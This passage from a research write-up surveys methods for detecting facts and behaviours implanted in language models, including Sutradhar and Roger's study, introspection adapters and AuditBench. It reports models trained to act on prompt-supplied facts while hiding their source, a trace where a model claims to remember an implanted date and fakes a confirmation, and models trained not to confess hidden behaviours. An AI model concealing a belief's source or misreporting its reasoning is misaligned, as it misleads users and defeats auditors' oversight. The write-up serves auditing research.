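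Without a log, the auditor can check the trace against an encyclopedia. This shows that the temperature is false but not whether someone implanted it, since language models also make mistakes on their own. The auditor can't detect an edit that implanted a true fact this way. Comparing the answer with the unedited model's, if a copy exists, is more informative but still doesn't identify the edit.

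### A fact in the prompt that the model claims to remember

The log should matter least for in-context edits, because the prompt contains the edit. Sutradhar and Roger's November 2026 study shows that training can break even this link. They aimed to implant facts as deeply as synthetic documents do, without a separate training run for each fact.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each, then trained one model on documents about many facts. Before each document, a tagged line in the system prompt stated the fact that the document assumed, and the model learned to generate the document from that line. Some documents covered true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat tagged facts as false. At test time, the researchers put a new fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. Their belief rate is the share of responses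 that act on the fact and never name the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

A second stage used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only if it acted on the fact without naming the fact's source anywhere, including in its chain of thought.

One published trace comes from the model before this second stage, when it had only had the document training. The tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the question was how old the company is. The model wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", assumed that the year was 2023, and subtracted. It then wrote a reminder to confirm the founding year, confirmed it without checking any source, and answered 28. The trace mentions the edited date, and the answer clearly depended on it, but the trace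 attributes the date to memory when it came from the tag in the prompt. An auditor who had kept only the output would look for a fault in the weights.

A model that states an implanted fact without marking it as an edit may not be lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so a statement that looks deceptive may be honest in context. Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words were terms such as "false" or "wrong" just after the model had read the tagged fact. The original model averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens found almost no difference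 between false and true facts in that model.

Pushback was the method's main weakness. When a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the fact, the original model kept to it in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and the model with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models trained on documents about a single fact kept to it more often. Pressing a model about a suspicious claim could therefore help an auditor tell whether a fact is in the prompt or in the weights, but a single conversation is weak evidence when the rates are near half.

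Sutradhar and Roger warn that their reward may have taught the model to stop naming the tag without strengthening its belief in the fact. Model size may also matter. After the document training, a larger Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, still usually cited the prompt when it acted on the tagged fact. It acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

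### Asking the model what was implanted

Someone without a log can also ask the model. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been finetuned on some false information and asked what it was. Some models trained without the tag and the web pages named the right subject, but models trained with both almost never did. The steps that stop a model from raising a fact in the wrong place also stop it from reporting the fact when asked.

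The models named the implanted fact about as often when the researchers asked instead for *true* information from recent training. The successes therefore don't show that the models could identify the fact as false. Its subject was prominent enough to come up in either case.

Two other approaches worked better. In the first, another model that did not know the fact questioned the edited model over four turns, which often led to an accurate identification. The second was to ask the edited model whether it had any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues attribute the success of this question to the many expressions of surprise in the documents, so removing them might also remove the clue.

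In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of copies of a model, each to have a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. A follow-up, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), gives "How did your behavior change after finetuning?" as a typical question.

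They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. Some of them had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. An investigating model identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. An attempt succeeded if any of ten guesses was right, so an auditor would still have to check the other guesses.

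These are behaviours, and a single fact may be harder to report. Training an adapter to report facts would require many copies of the model, each with a known edit. This is affordable, since the documents for one fact cost Slocum and colleagues about $80, but the adapter might still miss many of the edits in a model with thousands. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a model that had learned 52 related behaviours. The model reported 16 of them over 100 questions, compared with only two without the adapter, but an auditor who relied on that list would still miss more than two thirds of the changes.

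For weight edits, an auditor could instead try to recover the old fact. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered 80% of pre-edit facts with a trained prompt, and 49% when the prompt had to be readable text.

A model might also be able to report when it learned something, which would help identify edits, since they come last. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, finetuned a small Llama model on several sets of facts in sequence, using made-up names for people. Probes distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy. With two sets, further training enabled the model itself to name the right set for 79.8% of people left out of that training, compared with 50% for guessing.

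The Mathews edit would be a harder case because it changes one fact about someone the model already knew. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a test closer to this case, in which every person appeared in both sets but with different questions in each. Probes identified which set a question came from only about 60% of the time, and further training on the two sets mixed together removed even that weak signal.
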